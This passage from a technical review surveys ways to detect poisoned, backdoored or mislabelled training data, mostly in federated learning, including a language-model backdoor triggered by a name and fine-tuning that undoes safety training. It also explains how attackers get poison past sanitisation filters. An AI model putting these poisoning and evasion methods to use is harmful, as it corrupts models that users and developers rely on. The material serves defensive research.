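A further problem with judging a batch of data by itself is that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained a small digit classifier centrally on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

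Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone don't show whether the label 7 goes with the patch or with the shape of the digit. Clean images of the same digits rule out the shape, which leaves the patch. The researchers saw the same effect in language models. A model trained on 5,000 number lists, written by a model told to answer only in German, never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name that marked the poisoned lists.

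This is a problem for federated learning, where one client could hold the poison while the others hold the clean examples that contrast with it. A check that trains briefly on one client's batch, as lazy influence does, could rate the batch harmless even though the shared model is learning a backdoor from it.

### Tracing one wrong prediction

The obvious remedy is to score each training example using an input that the backdoor has made the model misclassify, instead of the clean validation set. The score then measures how much the example supports that wrong answer. FLForensics does the same for clients.

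Even then, standard influence functions do badly. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in three ways and trained a ResNet-18 network centrally on each version. Two of the attacks gave images false labels and added either a visible patch or a faint pattern across the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, altered images slightly and left the labels correct. Starting from one misclassified test image, they scored all 50,000 training images with EK-FAC influence functions, deleted the high scorers and retrained. They counted an attack as removed if it then worked less than 5% of the time, which happened in three of the six cases.

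It also flagged many clean images. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, it found all 500 poisoned images but flagged about 17,000 in total, a third of the dataset, for a precision of 2.9%. Under Witches' Brew, its precision on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%, lower than the 1% expected from flagging images at random.

Their remedy, Δ-Influence, looks at how the scores change when the test image changes:

1. Compute how strongly each training image supports the wrong answer on the misclassified test image.
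2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test image, give it a random label, and compute the support again.
3. Subtract the old support from the new.
4. Repeat this with several transformations, and flag the training images whose support falls sharply in nearly all of them.

A poisoned image supports one specific link, between the trigger and the attacker's label. Breaking the link makes its support collapse every time. A clean image may have high support for some unrelated reason, such as a similar background, and its support goes up under some transformations and down under others. (Anyone implementing the method should check the sign. Taken literally, the published formula would make a poisoned image's score rise.)

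| Attack | Dataset | EK-FAC recall | EK-FAC precision | Δ-Influence recall | Δ-Influence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Faint pattern | CIFAR-100 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Patch | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
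| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Δ-Influence removed the attack in all six cases. Its precision was several times higher than EK-FAC's, but in every case most of the images it flagged were clean. Its recall comes mostly from changing the label, and changing the image as well reduces false alarms. For the patch on CIFAR-10, changing only the label gave a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 4.0%.

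On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found under a fifth of the images poisoned by Witches' Brew, and over all possible thresholds it ranked poisoned images worse than chance. Yet retraining without the images it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while removing only the poisoned images it had missed left the rate at 100%. The researchers conclude that only a few of the poisoned images were doing any harm, and that the method found those. If so, recall is misleading here, because it counts harmless poisoned images that the method didn't flag as misses. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the flagged set also contained roughly 2,800 clean images, some of which may have helped the attack.

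Harm scores find poison more precisely when they draw on more misclassified test images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with a patch on a tenth of the training images, precision rose from 49% with one misclassified test image to 67% with five. Precision was higher than on CIFAR partly because poison was more common. Starting from a known poisoned *training* image is much less reliable, and doing so on CIFAR-10 left the Witches' Brew attack fully effective.

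Sindlinger and colleagues saw a similar benefit from subtraction in language models. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", the scores for a correct sentence picked out the relevant training sentences only after the researchers subtracted the scores for a matching incorrect sentence.

In a federation, each client could run steps 1 to 4 on its own examples if it had the test image and the shared curvature. But the test image would show a poisoner which of its triggers someone had discovered.

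### Poisons that mask one another

Similar poisoned examples can hide one another, as the average of a few numbers shows. Suppose the data are four 1s and twenty poisoned 6s, with 1 as the trusted number. The estimate is 5.17 and the validation loss is 8.7. Each 6 has a harm score of +3.5, slightly less than the +4 for a single 6 among four 1s, although the validation loss is now 17 times as great. The predicted reductions in loss from removing each 6 add up to 2.9, a third of the 8.7 reduction from actually removing all twenty.

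In a neural network the masking can be nearly complete. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) centrally trained networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, then added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to the training data. Networks trained with the zeros always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, while the answers of networks trained without them were close to chance, so the 150 images were clearly responsible.

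The influence function ranked frogs above the training zeros as the most influential images for a new zero. TracIn did better, but it didn't consistently rank zeros at the top either. This happened because each zero made the others easy to learn. Their training losses soon fell several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs, and their gradients shrank too. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty, and it makes each poisoned example appear less influential as the group becomes more effective.

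Their correction, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, it gives a score called GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_{i} \frac{\eta_i}{b}\; \frac{\nabla\ell(z;w_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};w_{t_i})}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z;w_{t_i})\rVert\;\lVert\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};w_{t_i})\rVert}$$

The sum runs over saved models, $b$ is the batch size, and $z_{\text{test}}$ is the suspicious input with the label the model gave it. A high value means $z$ pushed the model towards that label. Renormalisation improved every method tested on the frogs and aeroplanes, by up to 25 times on a combined measure of precision and recall. GAS performed best overall.

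A variant normalises each layer's gradient separately. In the backdoor tests, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so normalising the whole gradient at once would still have let those two layers dominate.

In further tests on four published attacks, again in centralised training, GAS identified the poison almost perfectly in a speech-recognition backdoor and in an attack that hid 50 poisoned sentences among 67,349 film-review phrases. It found most of the poison in the other two attacks, which were on images. All of these tests started from a known victim of the attack.

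Hammoudeh and Lowd identify attacked test inputs by looking for those with an unusually large number of very influential training examples. Most inputs have many weak influences and few strong ones, but an attack needs a cluster of strong ones to succeed. This method doesn't need a clean validation set, but the defender still has to examine an attacked input. For a backdoor, there may be no such input until the attacker uses the trigger.

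Renormalised scores work well for finding coordinated poison that the model has absorbed. Ordinary harm scores are better for finding scattered mistakes, because renormalisation hides the large gradient that makes a lone mislabelled example stand out.

Jia and colleagues adapted GAS to federated learning in their experiments with FLForensics and found its performance suboptimal. They found the same in centralised training when the data were unbalanced.

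### Harmful examples in language models

Fine-tuned language models are a hard test because a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with varying numbers of harmless examples. They trained the models centrally, but with LoRA, which federated instruction tuning also uses. With 230 harmless examples in the mixture, fine-tuning raised the Llama model's compliance with new harmful requests from 0.2% to 90%.

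They then looked for the training example with the most influence on a harmful answer. For the Llama model, the LiSSA method ranked a harmful example as most influential 95% of the time when half the examples were harmful. The rate fell to 41% when a quarter were harmful, and to 0.3% when 8% were, far below the 8% expected from a random choice. The Mistral model's rate also fell, from 83% to 21%.

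A simpler method compares the model's internal representations of the harmful request and each training example. It picked out a harmful example at least 96% of the time in every mixture, but a filter has to find all 20, and the method was much weaker at that. When 8% of the training examples were harmful, its 20 highest-ranked examples included about half of the harmful ones for the Llama model and 16% for Mistral.

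The researchers blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence and, most fundamentally, the fact that a change in parameters may not produce a matching change in behaviour. Other results are more positive. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses EK-FAC to find training examples that promote toxic text, then penalises them during training. The 2026 comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues had mixed results. In most of their tests, the relevant sentences scored higher on average than the rest. But when they tested facts such as the capital of France on a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both the country and the city, and 66% mentioned just one. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the scores could lead people to remove the wrong data.

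### Rare but correct examples

A harm score measures harm to the validation set, so it can't distinguish a wrong example from a correct example of a kind missing from that set. In the five-number example, the 6 gets the same score whether it is an error or a correct measurement from an unusual patient. If the validation set has the same mixture as the training data, four 1s and a 6, the validation gradient at 2 is zero, so every example scores zero.

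This failure is likely when client data is non-IID, because each client holds kinds of data that others lack. The closest evidence from federated learning is about detecting whole clients rather than individual examples. Lazy influence lost much of its precision on non-IID data, and FLForensics needed its second score to avoid flagging honest clients.

Starting from a particular wrong prediction gives unusual but legitimate examples some protection from removal. An unusual patient's record may strongly affect the loss on similar patients, but it seldom has much effect on one misread stop sign, so a search for the cause of the misreading would not flag it. A general clean-up based on average validation loss doesn't give this protection.

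### Attackers who know the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned data to get past five filters. These filters remove examples with a high training loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, or other outliers. With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Both classifiers were linear and trained centrally.

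They put many poisoned examples in almost the same place, so that each has close neighbours and none looks isolated. For a classifier with two classes, two distinct points are enough. They also treated the filter's rules as constraints and searched for the most damaging examples that satisfy them. One of their three attacks uses influence functions for this search. Another first picks "decoy" parameters, which do badly on the test data but fit the training data well, and then finds examples that lead training to those parameters. The poison has a low loss under the resulting model, so removing high-loss examples doesn't help. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) likewise notes that grouping poisons together easily breaks filters of this kind, which assume that poison lies far from clean data.

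The same approach works against a harm score, although none of the five filters was one. Suppose a filter deletes any example that scores above +3. A single 6 among four 1s moves the estimate to 2 and scores +4, so the filter catches it. Four 3s among four 1s also move the estimate to 2, but each scores only +1. The attacker needs three more examples to do this, so a limit on the amount of data per client would make it harder.

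These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure, which a malicious client usually doesn't know. A client can't see other clients' data, but it receives the global model in every round and may also receive $s$, which carries information about the validation set. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method still worked against an attacker who optimised the poison to evade it, so passing a filter is not always easy. But their defender computed the scores, and a malicious client that scores its own data can misreport them.

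## Do simpler filters applied before training work as well?

Deleting bad data before training would prevent the damage instead of repairing it, but harm scores are unreliable until the model has learned something. In the five-number example, the 6 scored as helpful while the estimate was still at 0. The gradients of a network with random parameters are similarly poor predictors of which examples will harm it later.

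One way around this is to train a warm-up model first and use it to compute the scores. Another is to use a signal other than influence, such as how badly a trusted model predicts an example's label or how unusual the example is.

### Warm-up models

The simplest warm-up is a few rounds of ordinary training on everybody's data, which requires no trusted examples. Tests of *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), a defence against label flipping, give an idea of how long this takes. Each client reports the global model's accuracy on its own training data, and the server gradually excludes clients that report low accuracy. With 40% of clients malicious, the model's accuracy on their flipped labels fell to nearly zero early in training on MNIST, and within 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. The final model reached 68.2% accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10, compared with 51.0% for plain averaging. But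 AntiFLipper excludes whole clients, and a malicious client can avoid exclusion by reporting a false accuracy.

A model warmed up on unfiltered data may also learn from the poisoned examples, and even a short warm-up could make backdoor images harder to find.

Training the warm-up model on trusted data, as lazy influence does, keeps the poison out, but it can make every harm score zero or make the sign of a score depend on the choice of validation examples. Suppose the warm-up model learns from the trusted number 1, so its estimate is 1. If the same number is also the validation set, the validation gradient is zero, and so is every harm score. With a separate validation number of 1.2, the 6 scores −1, because a slightly higher estimate would be closer to 1.2. With 0.8, it scores +1.

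Lazy influence is less vulnerable to this because it trains on the client's data and measures the actual change in loss. Moving the estimate halfway from 1 to 6 raises the loss for either validation number. An even simpler filter uses the loss under the warm-up model, which needs no extra training. At an estimate of 1, that loss is 12.5 on the 6 and 0 on each 1.

### Loss under a trusted model

Tuor, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning*, turn this loss into a filter:

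1. The server splits a trusted benchmark dataset in two and trains a benchmark model on one part.
2. It measures the model's loss on each example in the other part, which shows what losses are normal for good data.
3. Each client measures the same model's loss on each of its own examples and sends the losses to the server.
4. The server chooses a cut-off, $\lambda$, and the clients train only on examples whose loss is no higher.

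The cut-off should make the remaining client losses look as much as possible like the benchmark losses. Let $F_V(x)$ be the share of benchmark losses that are at most $x$, and $F_P^{\lambda}(x)$ the same share among the client losses that survive the cut-off. The server chooses

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda\, \max_x \left|F_V(x) - F_P^{\lambda}(x)\right|$$

The largest gap between the two curves is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For example, suppose the benchmark losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the clients' losses are the same four values plus 4 and 5. If the server keeps every example, the distance is one third, because all the benchmark losses are at most 0.4, but only four of the six client losses are. A cut-off of 0.3 reduces the distance to a quarter, and a cut-off of 0.4 reduces it to zero, so the server drops the examples with losses of 4 and 5.

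This filter should catch most flipped labels, since a model trained on clean data gives them a low probability. It should also catch backdoor images with false labels, which are often missed by harm scores. The benchmark model has never trained on the trigger, so an image of a dog with the trigger patch and the label "cat" has a high loss, like any other mislabelled dog.

Clean-label poison would usually pass the filter, because its labels are correct and its losses may be ordinary. The filter also drops correct examples that the benchmark model finds difficult. The server therefore needs benchmark data that cover every client's kind of data, which is hard when the clients' data are non-IID. The server also receives a loss for every example, which reveals less than a gradient but more than ordinary training does. A malicious client can send false losses, which can shift the cut-off for every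 client.

### Looking for label errors

Ovi, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2023) find examples at each client that are likely mislabelled and leave them out of local training, in *Confident federated learning to tackle label flipped data poisoning attacks*. The name suggests that the method is based on confident learning, an established way of finding label errors in a single dataset. Confident learning usually trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. It flags a picture labelled "dog" if the model is at least as confident that the picture shows a cat as it typically is for pictures labelled "cat".

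This approach can work without any trusted data if most of a client's labels are right, but it fails when the errors are consistent. If a client has relabelled all its dogs as cats, a model trained only on its data has no pictures labelled "dog" to learn from, so it can't predict the correct label. The client would need a model that had been trained on correctly labelled dogs elsewhere. A hospital that always records a diagnosis under the wrong code would have the same problem.

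Ovi and colleagues report detecting mislabelled examples with over 85% accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Like the 90% figure for FLDebugger, this is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels were wrong and how many correct ones the filter removed.

### Distance from the rest of the data

Other filters look for unusual examples. *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called FAVD and compares it with an earlier method, FedBary.

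FedBary uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that would turn one dataset into another. Turning client B's {1, 1, 6} into a reference dataset of 1s means moving the 6 by five, an average of 1.67 per number. Client A's {1, 1} needs no movement. The reference can be validation data or a barycentre, a kind of average of the clients' datasets. FedBary doesn't depend on a particular training algorithm.

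FAVD works on a network's internal features, written $\zeta(x)$, which are 512 numbers per image in the network it uses for CIFAR-10:

1. Each client computes the features of its examples, groups them into clusters, and calculates their means and covariances, which describe how the features vary together.
2. It adds random noise to these statistics and sends them to the server.
3. The server combines them into a global mean, $\mu_g$, and covariance, $\Sigma_g$, and sends these to the clients.
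4. Each client keeps an example only if its distance is below a threshold, $\gamma$:

$$(\zeta(x)-\mu_g)^{\top}\,\Sigma_g^{-1}\,(\zeta(x)-\mu_g) < \gamma$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the data vary a lot. The five numbers {1, 1, 1, 1, 6} have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so the distance is 16/4 = 4 for the 6 and 1/4 = 0.25 for each 1. A threshold of 1 would remove only the 6. But if there were twenty 6s and four 1s, the distance would be 0.2 for each 6 and 5 for each 1, and the filter would remove the 1s, which are the good data. FAVD has no trusted examples to prevent this, so it relies on good data being in the majority.

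FAVD filters before each round of local training, but it still needs a network to produce the features. Kumar and colleagues don't require that network to be pretrained, so in the first round the features may come from random parameters.

The distance rule also can't detect a flipped label, because relabelling a picture doesn't change its features. Kumar and colleagues leave label flipping to future work and suggest adding a check on whether features and labels agree. Their attack instead adds imperceptible noise to images until the client's model misclassifies them. They assume that filtering and training run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor where the client can't alter the programs. Many clients may not have such hardware.

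The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attack cost on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients.

| Malicious clients | Share of their images altered | No filter | FedBary | FAVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 39.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 30% | 58.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 30% | 61.4 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 100% | 70.9 | 12.9 | 11.0 |

The 39-point drop in the first column of results is surprising. One malicious client holds about 1% of the data, so adding faint noise to 30% of its images alters roughly 0.3% of the training set. In other experiments, averaging diluted a single client's bad data. If the unfiltered model was unusually fragile, filtering will help less elsewhere. The difference between FAVD and FedBary is also about as large as the reported variation in the results.

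FAVD did much worse in a small federation. When one of four clients holding chest X-rays was malicious, the attack lowered performance by 31.9 points without a filter and by 18.4 with FAVD, so more than half of the damage remained.

The filter takes little computation. Kumar and colleagues report an execution time of about 530 seconds with it, 485 without filtering and 710 with FedBary. The clients also have to send covariance matrices. For a larger network with 2,048 features, each matrix has about 4.2 million entries, or 17 megabytes at four bytes per entry.

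### TriGuard-FL

*TriGuard-FL* (2026) uses the same distance rule and adds two defences. It scores each client by how far its overall feature distribution is from the global one, and alters the updates of clients with poor scores instead of discarding them. Like FAVD, it needs neither validation data nor a pretrained model.

Its experiments also measure the effect of the distance filter alone. Fifty of the 100 clients altered half of their CIFAR-10 images, using a stronger noise attack that follows the model's gradients. The error rate under attack was 29.7% without a defence, 24.9% with the filter alone and 15.4% with the full system, so the filter alone achieved about a third of the full improvement. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment with 50 malicious clients, a filter with the same rule appeared to remove over 90% of the damage. The attacks differ, but it is safer to plan for the smaller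 effect.

The TriGuard-FL paper also tests its method on flipped labels, where it cut the error rate on non-IID CIFAR-10 from 28.4% to 13.8%, compared with 20.4% for FedBary. The client scores and altered updates probably account for most of the improvement, since the distance rule doesn't use labels. With a backdoor attack, the error rate fell from 53.2% to 36.8%, but the results don't include how often the trigger worked.

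Inconsistent metrics make the results harder to trust. The paper reports a "benign retention fidelity" of 0.78, which sounds like the share of clean examples that the filter keeps, but defines it as the share that the filter wrongly discards. The filter therefore discards either 22% or 78% of clean examples, depending on the reading. Neither figure fits the detection score of 0.91, which is the number of poisoned examples caught divided by the total number of examples caught, missed or wrongly flagged. If at most half of the data is poisoned, a score that high is possible only if the filter discards no more than about 10% of clean examples.

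The thresholds don't match either. If the mean and covariance come from the same data, the average squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of features. That average is 1 for the five numbers and would be 512 for the CIFAR-10 network. Kumar and colleagues try thresholds from 100 to 1,000, while *TriGuard-FL* recommends 0.0024. Using 0.0024 in the published formula without rescaling would delete almost everything.

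*TriGuard-FL* gives a running time of about 600 seconds, twice the 300 seconds for plain averaging. But its times for Krum, FLTrust and FedBary are identical to those Kumar and colleagues report, even though the two papers report using very different graphics processors, so the comparisons between methods deserve little weight.

### WAFFLE

*Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) presents WAFFLE, a method that does not need a partly trained global model. Each client summarises its data with a fixed mathematical transform. The Fourier transform, for instance, describes an image as a sum of waves, so noise or blur from a faulty camera changes the balance between fine and coarse waves. A small detector, trained on a condensed public dataset, uses these summaries to label clients as malicious before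 federated training starts.

WAFFLE evaluates each client as a whole, so it is suited to detecting faulty sensors and other problems that affect much of a client's data. A summary of the images alone would also miss flipped labels, even if the client had flipped all of them.

### Does the answer fit the question?

Language models offer another way around the timing problem, since federated instruction tuning starts from a pretrained model. Du, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FedDQC*, use this model to measure how well a response $a$ fits its instruction $q$:

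$$\text{IRA}(q,a) = L(a) - L(a \mid q)$$

Instruction-response alignment (IRA) measures how much the instruction lowers the model's loss on the response. It equals $L(a) - L(a \mid q)$, where $L(a)$ is the loss on the response alone and $L(a \mid q)$ is the loss when the model also has the instruction. If the instruction lowers the loss on a correct response from 30 to 12, the IRA is 18. If the response belongs to a different instruction, the loss might fall only from 30 to 29, for an IRA of 1.

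Each client scores its own examples and drops those below a shared threshold. The clients then train on the highest-scoring examples first and rescore the rest before each new stage. Scoring needs no validation set and took about 1% of the training time.

Du and colleagues damaged half of the training examples, mainly by swapping answers. For example, they paired a question about artery disease in mice with an answer about gum grafts. They also tested DataInf, an influence function designed for models trained with LoRA, and perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. The table shows the share of good examples after filtering, and the final accuracy on medical questions with five clients. The last column averages six tests with different kinds of damage, including swapped, shortened and noisy answers.

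| Filter | Good examples after filtering | Accuracy, swapped answers | Average accuracy, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| DataInf | 50.0% | 72.8% | 70.4% |
| Perplexity | 88.4% | 70.3% | 69.6% |
| FedDQC | 93.5% | 75.1% | 73.4% |

By the first measure, influence did no better than choosing examples at random, and the two simpler scores did far better. DataInf also took about 150 times as long as IRA, and longer than the roughly 300 minutes of ordinary training. Another problem was that Du and colleagues computed the influence scores after a 100-round warm-up on all the data, so the model had already learned from the bad answers.

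The accuracy figures are less one-sided. With swapped answers, DataInf beat perplexity by 2.5 points, although it kept far fewer good examples. Perhaps DataInf favoured examples that helped on the validation set for other reasons, or the shares in the first column come from a different kind of damage. FedDQC also benefits from its training order. When Du and colleagues used IRA only to select examples and trained on them in random order, accuracy was 72.5%, about the same as DataInf's 72.8%. IRA's selection did better than DataInf's on the other three subjects (finance, mathematics and molecular science).

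Swapped answers are also easy for IRA to detect, because they have nothing to do with the question. One of the paper's examples asks how many days a store of food will last, and the right answer is 12.5. A wrong answer of 12 would probably be harder to detect, because it fits the question almost as well. IRA can also reject good data, and it gave a low score to at least one correct example with a long, complicated question.

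### Comparisons with influence on the same poison

Du and colleagues directly compare a simple filter with influence scores in federated learning, but their bad data imitate poor-quality answers, not an attack. Kumar and colleagues and *TriGuard-FL* compare their filters with aggregation rules and FedBary, but not with influence functions. No published study appears to compare a pre-training filter with influence scores on the same deliberately poisoned federated data.

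The closest evidence from centralised training favours influence functions. In Koh and Liang's spam experiment, self-influence identified flipped labels better than training loss did. But the model used to compute those losses had trained on the flipped labels. A benchmark model trained only on clean data would not have fitted the flipped labels, so its losses should separate correct and flipped labels more clearly.

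For ordinary labelling mistakes, a loss filter is the better first choice if the server has enough representative trusted data. It needs only one prediction per example and no gradients or Hessian. There is more reason to use influence functions when the trusted data are limited to a few known errors, since these functions can trace a particular wrong prediction to the training examples that contributed to it.

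Deliberate poison could reverse FedDQC's advantage. If an attacker pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, the answers fit the instructions closely, so FedDQC would probably score these examples highly and train on them first.

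## Who removes flagged data, and what is gained and lost?

Only the client can delete a single example flagged by its harm score, because the server can act only on a whole update. A hospital that wants a good model will probably fix its 30 wrong diagnoses once it knows about them, ideally by correcting the labels so that it can keep the scans. A poisoner can refuse, or claim to have deleted the examples and keep training on them.

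### Checking what a client did

Special hardware, such as the trusted execution environments that FAVD relies on, can prevent the client from controlling the decision. *CrowdGuard* (2022), a defence against backdoors, assumes that the server and every client have such a protected area, and requires that another computer can remotely check which program is running inside it. These conditions are more realistic for hospitals than for phones.

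Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, use the protected area to record local training. Their system tracks the order of the training program's steps, monitors its important variables, and sends the server a signed report. The server includes an update in the average only if the report shows no tampering. If the scoring and deletion also ran inside the protected area, a client couldn't skip them.

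Cryptography can do a similar job without special hardware. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, audit a random sample of training steps:

1. Before training, each client publishes a commitment to each of its training inputs. A commitment is a digital fingerprint that hides the data but prevents the client from changing them later.
2. After each step, the client also commits to the gradient it computed.
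3. The system then picks some steps at random. A committee of computers repeats them using secure multi-party computation, which splits the data into secret pieces so that no member sees them.
4. The committee's gradient never matches the client's exactly, because the two calculations round numbers differently. The committee accepts the client's gradient if the difference is within a range measured beforehand on honest runs.

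A client that fails an audit loses a deposit, and its update is left out of the average. With five clients and a small image network, auditing 1% of training steps was about 99 times as fast as running all of them under secure multi-party computation, and about 626 times as fast as a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But at this audit rate, a client that cheats in one step has a 99% chance of escaping detection, and one that cheats in 100 steps still has a 37% chance, so the deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating.

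The committee could also enforce deletion by rejecting any audited step that uses a flagged input. However, each fingerprint includes a random number, so two copies of the same bad example have unrelated fingerprints. A client that expected an example to be flagged could commit to a spare copy at the start and use it after the first was flagged.

None of these methods can guarantee that a label is true. OPFL detected label flipping in its tests, presumably because the client changed the labels after committing to them, but Su and colleagues state that it does not prevent a client from training correctly on poisoned data. The same limit applies to *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), in which a client proves how similar its model is to one trained on clean data. The proof prevents the client from inventing the similarity figure, but the figure doesn't show whether any particular label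 is correct. A scan filed under the wrong diagnosis still passes every check if the hospital does the calculation correctly.

Clients may also want proof that the server follows the rules, since a dishonest server could exclude a competitor and blame the filter. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026), the server proves that it applied the published exclusion rule and averaged the remaining updates correctly. Creating and checking the proofs takes minutes at the scale tested. The proofs don't reveal which clients the server excluded, or how many, so that attackers can't learn how to stay just inside the limit. This also means that an honest client, such as a hospital, may never learn that the rule keeps excluding it.

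### Counting the honest clients lost

The figures for lazy influence, in which clients vote on one another's data, show how many honest clients a filter can wrongly flag. Thirty of the 100 clients were bad. Multiplying 30 by the recall gives the number of bad clients caught, and dividing that number by the precision gives the total flagged. The rest of the flagged clients are honest. These counts are approximate because the recall and precision are averages over eight runs.

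| Dataset | Client data | Bad clients caught (of 30) | Honest clients lost (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 29 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 28 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | 30 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-IID | 28 | 22 |

On non-IID CIFAR-10, the filter reduces the share of bad clients from 30% to about 3%, but it also removes 18% of the honest ones. On CIFAR-100, it removes almost a third of the honest clients. Rokvic and colleagues accept these losses because they consider including a mislabelled batch much worse than dropping a good one.

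The tradeoff is much worse when bad clients are rare. If only three of 100 clients were bad and the filter still flagged 18% of honest ones, it would remove about 17 honest clients to catch three bad ones. It would also flag at least one client when all were honest, because its clustering step always produces a low group.

Filters that flag single examples have the same problem. In their Δ-Influence experiments, Li and colleagues put a patch on a tenth of Imagenette's training images, then compared EK-FAC and Δ-Influence scores starting from one misclassified image. Both found at least 99% of the poison. But EK-FAC's precision was 22%, so it must have flagged about 45% of the dataset, and the retrained model's accuracy was 68.7%. Δ-Influence had a precision of 49% and flagged about 20% of the dataset, and the retrained model's accuracy was 79.7%.

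### Who is lost?

A filter is unlikely to drop honest clients at random. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of leaving out unusual clients. They simulated 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten clients holding only two, four or seven of the ten classes. Leaving these ten out made training converge in fewer rounds but significantly lowered accuracy. In another test, 80% of the clients had systematically wrong labels, and leaving them out greatly improved accuracy.

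A server therefore needs to tell unusual clients from mislabelled ones, and a simple performance test can't do that. Tsai and colleagues scored each client by the accuracy of its locally trained model on the server's test data. The score fell both when a client held fewer classes and when more of its labels were wrong. When scores vary widely, their selection method favours high-scoring clients. They admit this may be the wrong choice if missing classes cause the variation.

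Their experiment may understate the harm, because the other 90 clients had examples of every class. Suppose only two hospitals have patients with a rare disease, and a filter removes 32% of honest clients, as on non-IID CIFAR-100. If it chose them at random, it would remove both hospitals about 10% of the time, and the model would have no examples of the disease. The real risk is probably higher, because unusual data make a client more likely to be flagged. Overall accuracy would hardly change, so to detect the loss the server would need to compare recall on each class before and after the removal, which it could do only for classes in its validation set.

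### How much poison can remain?

A filter also misses some of the poisoned data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured how much this matters in centralised training. They damaged part of the training data, assumed the developer had found between 10% and 100% of the damaged examples, and retrained the model without the ones found.

In the first test, Goel and colleagues added a small white patch to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and gave them all the same label. Retraining brought no improvement when the developer had found fewer than 80% of these images. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, or 0.2% of the dataset. Results were similar when only 0.2% of the data was poisoned from the start, so a backdoor evidently needs very few examples.

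In the second test, half the cats and half the dogs had their labels swapped. Here retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the wrong labels. As with label flipping in federated learning, the correct labels counteract the remaining wrong ones.

A filter with 70% recall could therefore help quite a bit with careless labelling but be useless against a backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that retraining is not the gold standard when some bad data remain unidentified.

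The share of poisoned images that a filter must find also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues report that removing the effect of a faint pattern across the whole image required removing nearly all the poisoned images, while the effect of a patch was easier to remove. The Witches' Brew attack stopped working even though Δ-Influence had missed many of the poisoned images. It's therefore better to test the retrained model on the input that exposed the attack than to rely on recall.

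Selective synaptic dampening did work with only a tenth of the backdoor images. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. A backdoor seems to depend heavily on a few parameters, so a small sample of poisoned images is enough to find them. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and *Potion* (2024) describes the damage as severe. The method did not remove the effect of swapping cat and dog labels, which is spread over many parameters.

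### Filtering, retraining and unlearning

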